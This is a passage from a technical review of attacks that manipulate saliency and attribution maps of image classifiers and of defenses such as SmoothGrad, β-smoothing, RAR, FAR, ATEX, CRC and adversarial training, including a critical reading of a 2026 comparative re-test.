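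With all of these methods, it is unclear what a smoothed map explains. A reviewer of Dombrowski's NeurIPS 2019 paper asked how a map computed with different activation functions could still explain the original network. In the one-pixel example, the pixel has no effect on the relu network's output at $x=-0.5$, but the β-smoothed map gives it a score of 0.55.

The paper's supplement gives some evidence that the difference can be large on real networks. For Densenet-121, one of the image classifiers they attacked, Dombrowski and colleagues had to start their attack at $\beta=30$ instead of 10, because at lower values the softplus map no longer resembled the relu map. β-smoothing would use a value of about 1. They also note that gradient maps look more like those of other explainers as $\beta$ falls.

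The reviewer's question has a better answer for SmoothGrad. Wang and colleagues show that, with enough copies, its map is the exact gradient of a blurred score, which is the average score over noisy versions of the image. This quantity is well defined, but a doctor who asks why the network labeled a particular slide malignant may not realize that the map describes this average rather than the score for the slide itself. *On Smoothed Explanations* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the quality of smoothed maps on several properties and found them better than plain gradient maps in some settings and worse in others.

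### Undoing a manipulation and attacking the smoothed map

Dombrowski and colleagues ran two tests that are easy to confuse. In the first, they computed smoothed maps for images they had manipulated to fool a plain map. As they lowered $\beta$, the smoothed map's correlation with the attacker's target fell and its correlation with the original map rose. They report that this recovered the original explanation for all six explainers they had attacked. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad, which they ran with 10 noisy copies, had the same effect.

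This was a static test, because the attacker had designed her perturbation around the corners of the relu network and had no reason to account for their removal. A reviewer asked whether the experiments used these perturbations throughout or new ones made for the smoothed maps.

The second test did create new ones, which made it adaptive. In 100 targeted attacks, the attacker included the smoothed map in her loss function. On most images, the smoothed map ended up further from the target than the plain map by all three measures of similarity. The changes to the images were about as large as before or slightly larger, so smaller changes don't explain this result. SmoothGrad and β-smoothing did about equally well.

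Gradient masking does not explain why β-smoothing helped in this test. The test used softplus with $\beta=0.8$, which has a usable second derivative, so the attacker can compute exactly how the smoothed map responds to each pixel without a stand-in. In this respect, the smoothed map is easier to attack than the plain one.

But the attacks did not all have the same budget. The supplement lists the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the image. Multiplying the two gives a crude measure of how far the attacker could move the image in total. The table shows this product for gradient saliency and for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer.

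| Map under attack | Steps | Learning rate | Steps × rate, relative to the plain map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, plain | 1,500 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Gradient, β-smoothed | 500 | 0.00025 | 1/12 |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 1,500 | 0.003 | 3 |
| LRP, plain | 1,500 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| LRP, β-smoothed | 1,500 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| LRP, SmoothGrad | 1,500 | 0.0003 | 1.5 |

The attack on β-smoothed gradient maps used a third of the steps and a quarter of the learning rate of the attack on plain ones. Attack budgets were also smaller with smoothing for every other explainer except LRP. Dombrowski and colleagues plot the attack's step-by-step progress only for plain maps, so a reader can't tell whether the attack on smoothed maps was still improving when it ended.

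A smoother function is often easier to optimize, so 500 steps may have been plenty, and larger steps may have made the attack unstable, which would explain the lower learning rate. In the other rows of the table, β-smoothing improved robustness for LRP with an identical budget, and SmoothGrad was about as robust as β-smoothing even though the attacker had three times the budget used against plain gradient maps. The small budget therefore seems unlikely to account for the whole benefit. It could still account for some of it, and re-running the attack with more steps and several learning rates would take little compute by current standards.

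A second gap is that the test measured only whether the manipulated map came close to a chosen target. It therefore provides little evidence about an attacker who just wants to ruin the explanation, a case that Wang and colleagues tested.

### How much the theorem for SmoothGrad guarantees

Smoothing also has a more general theoretical justification. An explanation method is Lipschitz continuous with constant $\lambda$ if the distance between its maps for any two images is at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still presents Lipschitz stability as the mathematical fix for manipulated explanations and describes SmoothGrad as an approximation to it.

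Wang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for any network. If the score $f$ never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, then SmoothGrad's map satisfies

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\| \;\le\; \frac{2F}{\sigma^2}\,\|x-x'\|$$

Smoothing $f$ with noise limits its second derivatives, however jagged $f$ was. Everything in this formula is easy to compute, unlike the constant in the curvature bound, so one can calculate the guarantee for a realistic attack.

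Some limit on the difference between two maps exists anyway. With infinitely many copies, SmoothGrad's map equals the average of $f(z)(z-x)/\sigma^2$ over noisy images $z$, a formula that Wang and colleagues use in their proof. Since $|f(z)|\le F$, this average can't be longer than about $0.8F/\sigma$. Any two maps therefore differ by at most $1.6F/\sigma$, even if the images have nothing in common. The theorem only adds something when its limit is lower than this trivial one:

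$$\frac{2F}{\sigma^2}\,\|x-x'\| < \frac{1.6F}{\sigma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \|x-x'\| < 0.8\,\sigma$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes every value by 8 of the 255 intensity steps makes a change of length $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a tenth of the image's range of pixel values, so at most 0.1. If $f$ is a probability, then $F=1$, and at $\sigma=0.1$ the theorem's limit on how far the map can move under this attack is 348, which is weaker than the trivial limit of 16.

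With this noise level, the theorem is informative only for changes shorter than 0.08. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about a third of an intensity step. A more careful calculation lowers the theorem's constant from 2 to about 0.97, but this raises the threshold only to 0.16. Extending the guarantee to the full attack by adding noise would require $\sigma\approx 2.2$, more than twice the distance from black to white, which would leave very little of the image.

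The noisy copies of the original and altered images hardly overlap, even though a typical noise vector with $\sigma=0.1$ has a length of about 5.5, compared with 1.74 for the perturbation. The noise spreads over 3,072 directions, so its size in the one direction that the attacker chose is only about 0.1. The perturbation moves the center of the noise by 17 standard deviations in that direction.

More noise also shrinks the map, since its length is at most $0.8F/\sigma$. The Lipschitz constant can therefore be small because the whole map is small, even if the order of the pixels changes completely. The theorem also covers nearby images with different labels, so a strong guarantee would help an explanation-preserving attacker.

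*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) derives a different bound, which assumes that the length of the gradient never exceeds some value $G$. The paper gives the Lipschitz constant as $G/(2\sigma)$, which is too small when the gradient can change sign. For example, when $f(x)=|x|$, $G=1$ and SmoothGrad's map changes at a rate of $0.8/\sigma$ near zero. Two maps can never differ by more than $2G$, so with the constant corrected to $0.8G/\sigma$, the bound is informative only for input changes shorter than $2.5\sigma$, or 0.25 in the CIFAR-10 example. That is better than 0.08, but still only a seventh of the length of the attack.

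They also prove that SmoothGrad, with enough noisy copies, gives the same map as C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to continuous features and fits an unweighted linear model. The bound therefore also applies to C-LIME, which is a perturbation explainer. Standard LIME for images grays out whole segments instead, so the proof does not cover it. The bound limits how much the map changes between nearby inputs, but it does not stop a scaffolding attack, in which the attacker rigs the model.

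All of this applies to the average over infinitely many noisy copies. With a finite number $N$, a relu network's SmoothGrad map still jumps whenever a copy crosses a kink, though each jump is only $1/N$ as large as the jump in that copy's gradient. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that halving the sampling error takes about four times as many copies, although in their experiments the maps stabilized with far fewer copies than the theory predicted they would need. *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) likewise points out that sampling usually approximates the smoothed gradient with limited precision.

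So the theory explains why smoothing should help, but it guarantees almost nothing against the attacks people run. Certified versions of smoothing change the method to get more usable guarantees, while the evidence for ordinary SmoothGrad comes from experiments.

### Direct and transferred attacks

Wang and colleagues directly attacked gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 classifier, and 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and a set of flower photographs with the smaller ResNet-20. They ran Ghorbani's top-$k$ attack, which demotes the highest-scoring pixels, and Dombrowski's targeted attack. Each attack ran for 50 iterations and could change each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 intensity levels. They compared the attacked map with the original, so the test covers an attacker who wants to change the map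 in any way.

They also tested, on 200 ImageNet images, whether perturbations made against plain saliency maps also work against SmoothGrad. An attacker might try this to save computation, since an attack on SmoothGrad with 50 copies takes roughly 50 times as much computation per step as an attack on plain saliency. They used an attack that moves the saliency map's center of mass.

The published scores are areas under a curve across the four limits. The averages below are those scores divided by the width of the curve, which is 3 when each doubling of the limit counts as 1. Cosine distance is 0 for two maps that point in the same direction and 1 for maps at right angles.

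| Explainer (ImageNet) | Top-1,000 overlap, direct top-$k$ attack | Top-1,000 overlap, attack made for plain saliency | Cosine distance, direct top-$k$ attack | Cosine distance, attack made for plain saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 24% | 24% | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35% | 34% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 46% | 48% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Uniform Gradient | 51% | 51% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

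On ImageNet, smoothing roughly doubles the number of top pixels that remain and halves the cosine distance. Under the direct top-$k$ attack, the center of mass of the Uniform Gradient map moved about a quarter as far as that of the plain map. This is encouraging because Ghorbani and colleagues found that this measure best matches what people see. Even so, about half of the most important pixels dropped out of the top 1,000.

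The CIFAR-10 results are less favorable to SmoothGrad. Its average top-20 overlap under the top-$k$ attack was 25 percent, compared with 17 percent for plain saliency and 28 percent for Integrated Gradients, which does no smoothing of this kind. Its average rank correlation was 0.56, lower than plain saliency's 0.62. SmoothGrad was clearly better only on the center of mass, which moved about two thirds as far as it did for plain saliency.

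Uniform Gradient's result on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret. Its top-20 overlap was 98 percent, but on the other three measures it was about as vulnerable to this attack as plain saliency. The overlap stayed between 98 and 99 percent for every attack and training method tested, which looks more like a quirk of the measurement than robustness. A NeurIPS (2020) reviewer complained that the paper did not measure how much the results vary from image to image, and that the smoothed methods did not consistently beat the alternatives in this experiment. The reviewer still considered the results promising.

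Wang and colleagues conclude that smoothing lowers the risk from perturbations made for another explainer, and the transfer results support this when compared down the table's columns. The comparison across the rows is more troubling for the defender, because an attack prepared on the plain map, without knowledge of the smoothing, damaged the smoothed maps as much as an attack aimed directly at them.

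Smoothing may leave an informed attacker nothing extra to exploit, but the direct attack may also have been too weak. An attacker who targets SmoothGrad can always submit the transferred perturbation if she finds nothing better, and 50 steps of searching with the right objective should usually improve on it. Ghorbani and colleagues ran 300 steps, and Dombrowski's attacks on SmoothGrad ran 1,500. In evaluations of defenses against adversarial examples, a direct attack that did no better than a transferred one was often a warning sign. The comparison here is loose because the two experiments used different attacks and different numbers of images.

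Wang and colleagues do not report how many top pixels the smoothed maps lose when the photograph is changed at random rather than attacked, which makes the defense harder to judge. Two SmoothGrad maps of the same unaltered photograph will not have identical top pixels if each uses fresh noise, and random changes to the photograph disturb the ranking further, as Ghorbani and colleagues found for plain maps. If the smoothed maps lose 40 percent of their top pixels to random changes alone, the attacks achieved little and the defense did well. If they lose 5 percent, the attacker caused most of the damage.

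### Changes that are not additive

Every test so far limited or measured the change to each pixel separately. Ajalloeian and colleagues also let the attacker make non-additive changes, such as shifting or recoloring parts of the image. They found that smoothed maps are robust mainly against additive attacks, and that combining additive and non-additive changes can still manipulate them.

Any altered image is the original plus some difference, so additive attacks differ from shifts and recolorings in how the attacker constructs the change and what limits she observes. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph contains a sharp vertical edge between black and white that runs from top to bottom. Sliding the edge sideways by a fifth of a pixel changes 96 values by 51 intensity steps each. A person would hardly notice, yet each change is more than six times the usual limit of 8. The length of the whole change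 is 1.96, more than an additive attacker could achieve by altering all 3,072 values by 8 steps. Recoloring can also change many values by large amounts, as long as similar colors change together.

Smoothing offers no obvious protection against attacks that move an image's edges or alter its colors. SmoothGrad averages over copies with independent noise at each pixel, and this noise rarely produces anything that looks like such a change. The Lipschitz theorem is already uninformative for ordinary additive attacks, and it is even less informative for larger changes.

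Whether this result breaks the defense depends on what the defenders claimed. Wang and colleagues defined an attack as a perturbation whose norm stays within a stated limit. Even an adaptive attacker has to stay within that limit, and shifting an edge exceeds it. On that reading, Ajalloeian and colleagues changed the threat model and left the original claim intact. The literature on adversarial examples supports this view, since researchers there still consider adversarial training a success even though it offers limited protection against other kinds of change.

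The case against the defense rests on what users need. Dombrowski and colleagues introduced the problem with the example of a doctor who relies on an explanation and cannot see that someone has altered the image. Limiting the norm of the change was a convenient way to keep it invisible, but their attack did not enforce a fixed limit. They also presented smoothing as a way to make explanations more resilient to manipulation in general. If an attacker can regain control of the map by adding a slight shift that the doctor can't see, smoothing has failed at the job they proposed it for.

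Both readings are sound, but they concern different claims. Ajalloeian and colleagues refute the broad claim that smoothing makes explanations trustworthy whenever the image looks unaltered, but not the narrower claim that smoothed maps resist small additive changes better than plain maps do. Any defense does worse when the attacker has more freedom, so finding out how much of the damage comes from a weakness specific to smoothing would require comparing the combined attack with a larger additive attack that is equally hard to see. Shifts also complicate measurement, because if an object and its explanation both move by a pixel, a pixel-by-pixel comparison counts a correct map as manipulated.

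Smoothing has withstood adaptive attacks by its proposers within the original limits, and the benefit is clearer on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. But those attacks were modest, and some had a smaller budget than the attacks on undefended maps. An informed attacker can defeat smoothing outside those limits.

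## Training networks to give stable attributions

Smoothing leaves the network as it is. Another group of defenses retrains the network so that its maps change less when someone alters the input. Most of them add a penalty to the usual training loss $\ell$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} d\big(h(x+\delta),\,h(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two maps and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Computing the maximum takes a lot of computation because the defender has to search for the most damaging change to every training image. Some defenses run that search, others use a random change instead, and one uses no altered images.

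Retraining a network adds no component for an attacker to bypass, so an existing attack run on the retrained network already uses its gradients. The usefulness of such a test depends mostly on whether the attack takes enough steps with suitable settings and whether its loss matches the attacker's goal.

### Training on the worst change

Robust Attribution Regularization, or RAR, uses Integrated Gradients in an unusual way. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, take the original image $x$ as the baseline instead of a black image. They then attribute the change in the training loss between $x$ and an altered image $x'$ to individual pixels. With $\text{IG}(x,x')$ for these scores, their two objectives are

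$$\text{IG-NORM:}\quad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x)+\lambda\max_{x'}\|\text{IG}(x,x')\|_1\Big]$$

$$\text{IG-SUM-NORM:}\quad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{\ell(x')+\beta\,\|\text{IG}(x,x')\|_1\big\}\Big]$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of the scores. Both objectives use worst-case perturbations, which the defender finds with the usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated gradient steps and clips the result to the limit.

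The scores have a useful connection to ordinary adversarial training. As in any Integrated Gradients map, they add up to the total change, which here is $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$. If the defender penalized this sum instead of the absolute values, with $\lambda=1$, IG-NORM would become

$$\ell(x)+\max_{x'}\{\ell(x')-\ell(x)\}=\max_{x'}\ell(x')$$

which is adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore already limits how much attributions can change, but the limit is weak because positive and negative scores can cancel. If one pixel adds 5 to the loss and another subtracts 5, the loss stays the same and adversarial training has nothing to correct, whereas RAR's penalty is 10. Chen and colleagues prove that the two objectives coincide for networks with a single layer. There, the worst perturbation moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so nothing cancels.

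Chen and colleagues tested RAR by running Ghorbani's attack directly on the Integrated Gradients maps of the retrained networks. On a set of flower photographs, an ordinary network's map kept 8 percent of its top 1,000 pixels after the attack, compared with 56 percent for an adversarially trained network and 65 and 66 percent for the two versions of RAR, IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM. Most of the improvement came from adversarial training alone. On rank correlation, IG-NORM did slightly worse than adversarial training on two of the four datasets, although Chen and colleagues describe RAR as consistently better.

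The researchers also reported that the training had not worked very well. On MNIST, IG-NORM training stopped with a prediction loss of about 1 and an attribution penalty still between 10 and 20. Training was unstable on deeper networks, which they link to the method's use of second derivatives.

*FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) generalized the approach to any differentiable explainer and any differentiable measure of distance between maps. Its objective has the form given at the start of this section, with the option of attacking the prediction at the same time. Its two versions, AAT and AdvAAT, both use Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and measure distance by the Pearson correlation. AAT penalizes the worst change in the map and computes the prediction loss on the clean image. AdvAAT looks for one altered image that makes both the prediction loss and the map distance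 large.

Their tests used Ghorbani's top-$k$ attack, with seven steps and three restarts. The attack used in training had the same settings, so the networks were tested against almost exactly the attack they had been trained to resist. Seven steps could move a pixel by a total of at most 1.2 times the permitted limit, which leaves an attacker who starts in a bad direction little room to reverse. The same paper used 40 steps to attack predictions.

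The published attack also stops as soon as a step changes the predicted class. It could therefore stop early on the AAT network, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.4 percent under a separate attack on its predictions. An attack that penalized changes in the prediction, as Dombrowski's did, could keep searching.

Under the seven-step attack, the top-100 overlap on CIFAR-10 was 17 percent for an ordinary network, 66 percent after adversarial training, 86 percent for AAT and 90 percent for AdvAAT. The two new methods, AAT and AdvAAT, classified about 73 percent of clean images correctly, compared with 80 percent for adversarial training. The ranking may well be right, but the overlap figures for the three defended networks are probably too high.

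Ivankay and colleagues handled ReLU carefully, using softplus only for the second derivative and leaving the attribution map itself unchanged, much as BPDA keeps a defense's real step on the forward pass. They also found that an extreme value of softplus's parameter $\beta$ made the second derivatives vanish, and the attack then failed to find good perturbations even on an undefended network.

### Penalizing curvature and training on random changes

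Smooth Surface Regularization, the training defense of Wang and colleagues, avoids altered images altogether. A small perturbation of length $r$ changes the gradient by at most about $r$ times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures curvature in the most sharply bending direction. The defender adds this eigenvalue $\xi_{max}$ to the training loss, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\,\xi_{max}(x)\big],\qquad H\approx W\big(\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

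The columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores, and $p$ is the list of class probabilities. The formula requires no second derivatives of the network, and the defender can compute the eigenvalue from a matrix with only one row per class.

Within each linear piece of a relu network, the loss curves only because of the softmax, and the formula measures only this curvature. It leaves out the kinks between pieces, where the gradients of the class scores jump. With two classes, $\xi_{max}$ equals $p_1(1-p_1)\|w_1-w_2\|^2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the gradients of the two class scores. If the network becomes more confident and $p_1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the penalty falls by a factor of 250 even if neither gradient changes. The penalty can still help by making the gradients shorter, but it is a rather indirect way to keep a saliency map stable.

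Wang and colleagues tested the defense on 500 CIFAR-10 images with the same two 50-step attacks they had used on smoothed maps. The scores below are the top-20 overlap for gradient saliency, averaged over the four perturbation limits.

| Training | Ghorbani's top-$k$ attack | Dombrowski's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17% | 16% |
| Smooth Surface Regularization | 23% | 27% |
| Adversarial training | 14% | 35% |

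Which defense is better depends on the attack, and both kept fewer than half of the top pixels. The adversarial training was also weak, because it only covered perturbations up to a length of 0.25. On images scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by 2 intensity steps, the smallest limit tested, is a perturbation of length 0.43. IG-NORM gave the most robust maps in this comparison, but it took the longest to train and lost the most accuracy.

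ATEX, short for Adversarial Training on EXplanations, has a slightly misleading name, because its perturbations are random. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, start from a trained network $f$ and fine-tune a copy $g$. For each image $x$, the defender

1. computes a SmoothGrad map of $x$ and moves the image a random distance along it, to $x^i$;
2. moves from there a random distance in a random direction perpendicular to the map, to $x^p$;
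3. trains $g$ to give $x^p$ the same output that $f$ gives $x^i$.

The objective is

$$\min_g\sum_x\Big[L\big(g(x),f(x)\big)+\alpha\sum_{x^i}\sum_{x^p}L\big(g(x^p),f(x^i)\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ measures the difference between two outputs. If moving perpendicular to the map never changes the output, the gradient has to point along the map. ATEX therefore steadies the gradient by training on outputs alone, without second derivatives.

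Tang and colleagues ran two attacks on gradient saliency, one that raises the scores in a random 5 × 5 region and one that suppresses the 50 highest-scoring pixels. They used small softplus networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. On Fashion-MNIST, the suppressing attack at the largest perturbation left 70 percent of the top pixels in place in networks trained with ATEX and 48 percent in those trained without it. Using softplus instead of relu avoided gradient masking, but the team trained a separate network for each attack size, with perturbations of that size, so the defender always knew how large the attack would be.

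The Cosine Robust Criterion (CRC) compares the attribution map of each clean image with that of a randomly perturbed copy. According to Hahnemann and colleagues, it draws the perturbation uniformly within the permitted limit, then uses both the cosine similarity and the Euclidean distance between the two maps. CRC's developers designed it for attacks that preserve the model's prediction and tested it against manipulation with four explainers: gradient saliency, gradient times input, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation.

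Random perturbations take little compute to generate, but they are a poor substitute for an attacker's. Suppose that all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image have an equally strong effect on one score in the map. If an attacker changes every value by $\epsilon$ in the right direction, all 3,072 effects add up. Random changes within the same limit mostly cancel, and their typical effect is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3\times 3072}=96$. Training on random changes still reduces curvature on average, and if it removed all curvature, no attack would work. But a single sharply curved direction among 3,072 adds very little to the penalty, and an attacker may need only that direction to succeed.

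### The 2026 re-test

The papers proposing these defenses used different datasets, explainers and attacks, so their results are hard to compare. Hahnemann and colleagues ran the first broad test under common conditions. They trained three ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10, defended each in nine ways, and attacked their Grad-CAM maps with pixel changes of up to 8 of the 255 intensity steps.

Three of the nine defenses were standard adversarial training methods, which do not take explanations into account. PGD-AT is the method of Madry and colleagues. TRADES trains on clean images and penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and attacked copies. MART is similar but gives more weight to images the network is unsure about. Hahnemann and colleagues added map penalties to each of these three methods to create X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART. They consider X-PGD-AT equivalent to FAR when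 applied to Grad-CAM. The last three defenses were RAR, ATEX and CRC.

The attack was much stronger than those in the original papers. It ran for 500 steps. In a preliminary study, manipulated maps had needed at least 200 steps to converge, while the damage to predictions leveled off much sooner. The researchers trained 435 networks and, for each network and attack goal, searched 100 combinations of the step size and the weight given to the map. Repeating the study would take about 16,320 hours on A100 graphics processors, a lot for such small images.

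In the targeted attacks, the attacker tried to make the map show a square. Seven people judged whether each map in a sample was close to the square. For the fooling rate, Hahnemann and colleagues set the cutoff for success at a mean squared error of 0.084, which best matched the majority's judgments.

A comparison of attack losses on undefended networks, made before any defense was tested, shows how a weak test can mislead. The attacker wanted to make the network predict the wrong class and to make a square appear in the attribution map. The obvious method is to maximize the usual prediction loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class, while also pulling the map toward the square. This fooled only 22.6 percent of maps.

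The prediction loss has no upper limit, so the attack can always increase it by making the network more confident in an answer that is already wrong. When the probability $p$ of the correct class falls from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$, the loss rises by 9.2 but the predicted class doesn't change. The mean squared error between two maps with scores from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1, so the prediction loss dominates the attack's search.

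The better attack chooses the most likely wrong class and maximizes its probability. That loss cannot fall below zero, so once the network is confident in the wrong class, the attack can improve little except by changing the attribution map. The fooling rate rose to 99.3 percent, and no prediction remained correct. Hahnemann and colleagues had tried 1,000 settings for each method, so poor tuning does not explain why the first attack failed. Someone who tested only the first attack could have concluded that more than three quarters of an undefended network's maps were safe.

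The table below gives the main results for prediction-preserving attacks. Its last column shows the mean squared difference between clean and attacked maps when the attacker wants any map unlike the original.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, square target | Change in map, no target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0.329 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.021 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.023 |
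| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.017 |
| X-PGD-AT (FAR equivalent) | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.303 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.037 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.098 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.294 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.098 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.175 |

Ordinary adversarial training kept the fooling rate near zero, although it did not use attribution maps in training. RAR and the FAR equivalent gave almost no protection. ATEX and CRC stopped more than half of the attacks on average, but CRC's results varied widely between the three networks. Ordinary adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points. It was also faster, taking about 95 seconds per pass through the data, compared with about 600 for RAR and the three extensions and 757 for ATEX.

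### What the failures depended on

The results for RAR and the FAR equivalent need careful interpretation because the networks in the table were trained on prediction-preserving attacks. Hahnemann and colleagues also trained versions on other attacks and tested them against the same attacker. The next table gives the fooling rates for the square target.

| Attack used in training | FAR equivalent | RAR |
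|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Explanation-preserving | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Prediction-preserving, square target | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Prediction-preserving, no target | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Dual, square target | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Dual, no target | 1.6% | 0.5% |

Both methods failed when they trained networks on the same kind of attack later used in testing, but worked when the training attacks were also designed to change the prediction.

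Two features of the experiments help explain this result. First, a prediction-preserving attacker pushes the network toward the true class, so the attacked images are easier to classify than clean ones. The FAR equivalent classified all of them correctly. Training on such images does not make predictions robust, so any protection has to come from the map penalty. Second, the search for good training settings used short runs of three passes through the data, with three more for the most promising candidates. Hahnemann and colleagues acknowledge that the search found no satisfactory settings for these attacks except with X-TRADES.

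Only some of the original versions of RAR and FAR resemble the versions that failed. IG-SUM-NORM and AdvAAT both search for images that raise the prediction loss and disturb the map together, which is closer to the dual attacks in the second table. AAT is closer to the versions that failed. The re-test also replaced RAR's penalty with a direct comparison between two Grad-CAM maps, because the original formula only makes sense for Integrated Gradients. The main result therefore shows that a RAR-like penalty can fail completely, but IG-SUM-NORM as published might have resisted the attack.

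The case for ordinary adversarial training still holds after this correction, because the successful versions of RAR and FAR performed about as well but took six times as much computation. RAR trained on dual attacks with the square target kept 82.1 percent clean accuracy, slightly more than TRADES, but its attribution maps changed slightly more under the untargeted attack.

X-TRADES is the strongest argument for explanation-aware training. When trained against the square, it had a fooling rate of 0.2 percent and classified 88.1 percent of clean images correctly, 8 points more than TRADES. A defender concerned only with attacks that preserve the prediction might reasonably prefer it. But when an attacker targeted only the prediction, its accuracy fell to 9.6 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for TRADES. A hospital, for example, could not safely assume that an attacker able to alter its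 scans would not also try to change the diagnosis.

The choice of target map in training seems to matter much less than the kind of attack. X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES, X-MART and RAR were trained on dual attacks that highlight one half of the image, then tested on attacks that highlight the other half. The fooling rate never exceeded 1 percent.

### Maps that never change

A network could pass any stability test by producing the same map for every input. Suppose the original network gives a four-pixel image the map (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the retrained network gives every image the map (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). No attack can change this map, so the difference between clean and attacked maps is zero, and the fooling rate for a square would also be zero. But the map would be useless to a doctor because it would look the same for a slide with a tumor and a healthy one.

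A network can satisfy some training objectives by producing a constant map, even if that map is uninformative. The RAR loss in the re-test compares only two maps from the network in training, one clean and one attacked. A constant map minimizes that penalty, which does not reward informative maps. Hahnemann and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations, including those of RAR and FAR, largely overlooked the problem because they measured maps from one network at a time.

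Their solution is to compare two networks, the original with weights $\theta'$ and the defended one with weights $\theta^*$. If $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked image, two of their measures are

$$\text{fidelity}=\mathbb{E}\big[d(h_{\theta'}(x),\,h_{\theta^*}(x))\big],\qquad \text{deviation}=\mathbb{E}\big[d(h_{\theta'}(x),\,h_{\theta^*}(\tilde{x}))\big]$$

A low fidelity value is good, despite the name, because it means the defense itself changed the clean maps little. Deviation also includes the effect of the attack. In the four-pixel example, fidelity is 0.0125, which reflects the change that the stability score missed.

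CRC looks slightly more stable than ATEX under the targeted prediction-preserving attack, because its maps moved by 0.059 and ATEX's by 0.067. But CRC's fidelity was 0.108, compared with 0.050 for ATEX. CRC's clean maps had a correlation of only 0.34 with the original network's maps, which means much of the original explanation was lost even without an attack.

The three standard forms of adversarial training had fidelity values between 0.036 and 0.047, and their clean maps had correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 with the originals. Constant maps therefore do not explain their success. The maps still differed substantially from the originals, with structural similarity scores between 0.50 and 0.58.

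Fidelity also has a weakness, because it treats the original network's maps as the standard. Adversarial training can teach a network to rely on different features, in which case a correct explanation of the new network should differ from the old one. A large difference between the two networks' maps may therefore mean either that the defense has damaged the explanation or that the explanation correctly reflects a change in the network. It would help to compare this difference with the one between the maps of two ordinary networks trained from different starting weights. Ivankay and colleagues found that such networks can have nearly identical accuracy but noticeably different gradient maps.

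### How far the result extends

The re-test covers small photographs, one small network and one explainer. Hahnemann and colleagues expect the findings to carry over to larger datasets and networks, but leave this for others to check.

Grad-CAM suits a study of this size because it is fast and easy to manipulate, but using it is also the study's most important limitation. RAR was built around Integrated Gradients, ATEX was built around gradient saliency, and CRC's original evaluation did not include Grad-CAM. For ATEX and CRC, the researchers also used previously published training settings instead of searching for new ones. An informed attacker has therefore beaten ATEX and CRC on an explainer they were not designed for, which is weaker evidence of how they would perform on the explainers they were designed for.

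The attack also pushes every image toward its true class, whereas a truly prediction-preserving attack would keep whatever class the network first predicted. Under attack, the accuracy of PGD-AT rose from 76.1 to 95.9 percent, so the attack corrected the network's prediction for about a fifth of the images. This extra task may have made the attack slightly less effective against the adversarially trained networks, but it can't explain a fooling rate of 0.3 percent, because most images needed no correction.

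There are only partial explanations for why ordinary adversarial training stabilizes attributions so well. One relies on the link between the loss and the sum of the attributions, but large changes in individual attributions can cancel in that sum. Wang and colleagues offer another, based on the fact that adversarial training, to a first approximation, penalizes the length of the gradient, and two short gradients can't be far apart. But software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which removes differences in length, and a short gradient can change direction as easily as a long one.

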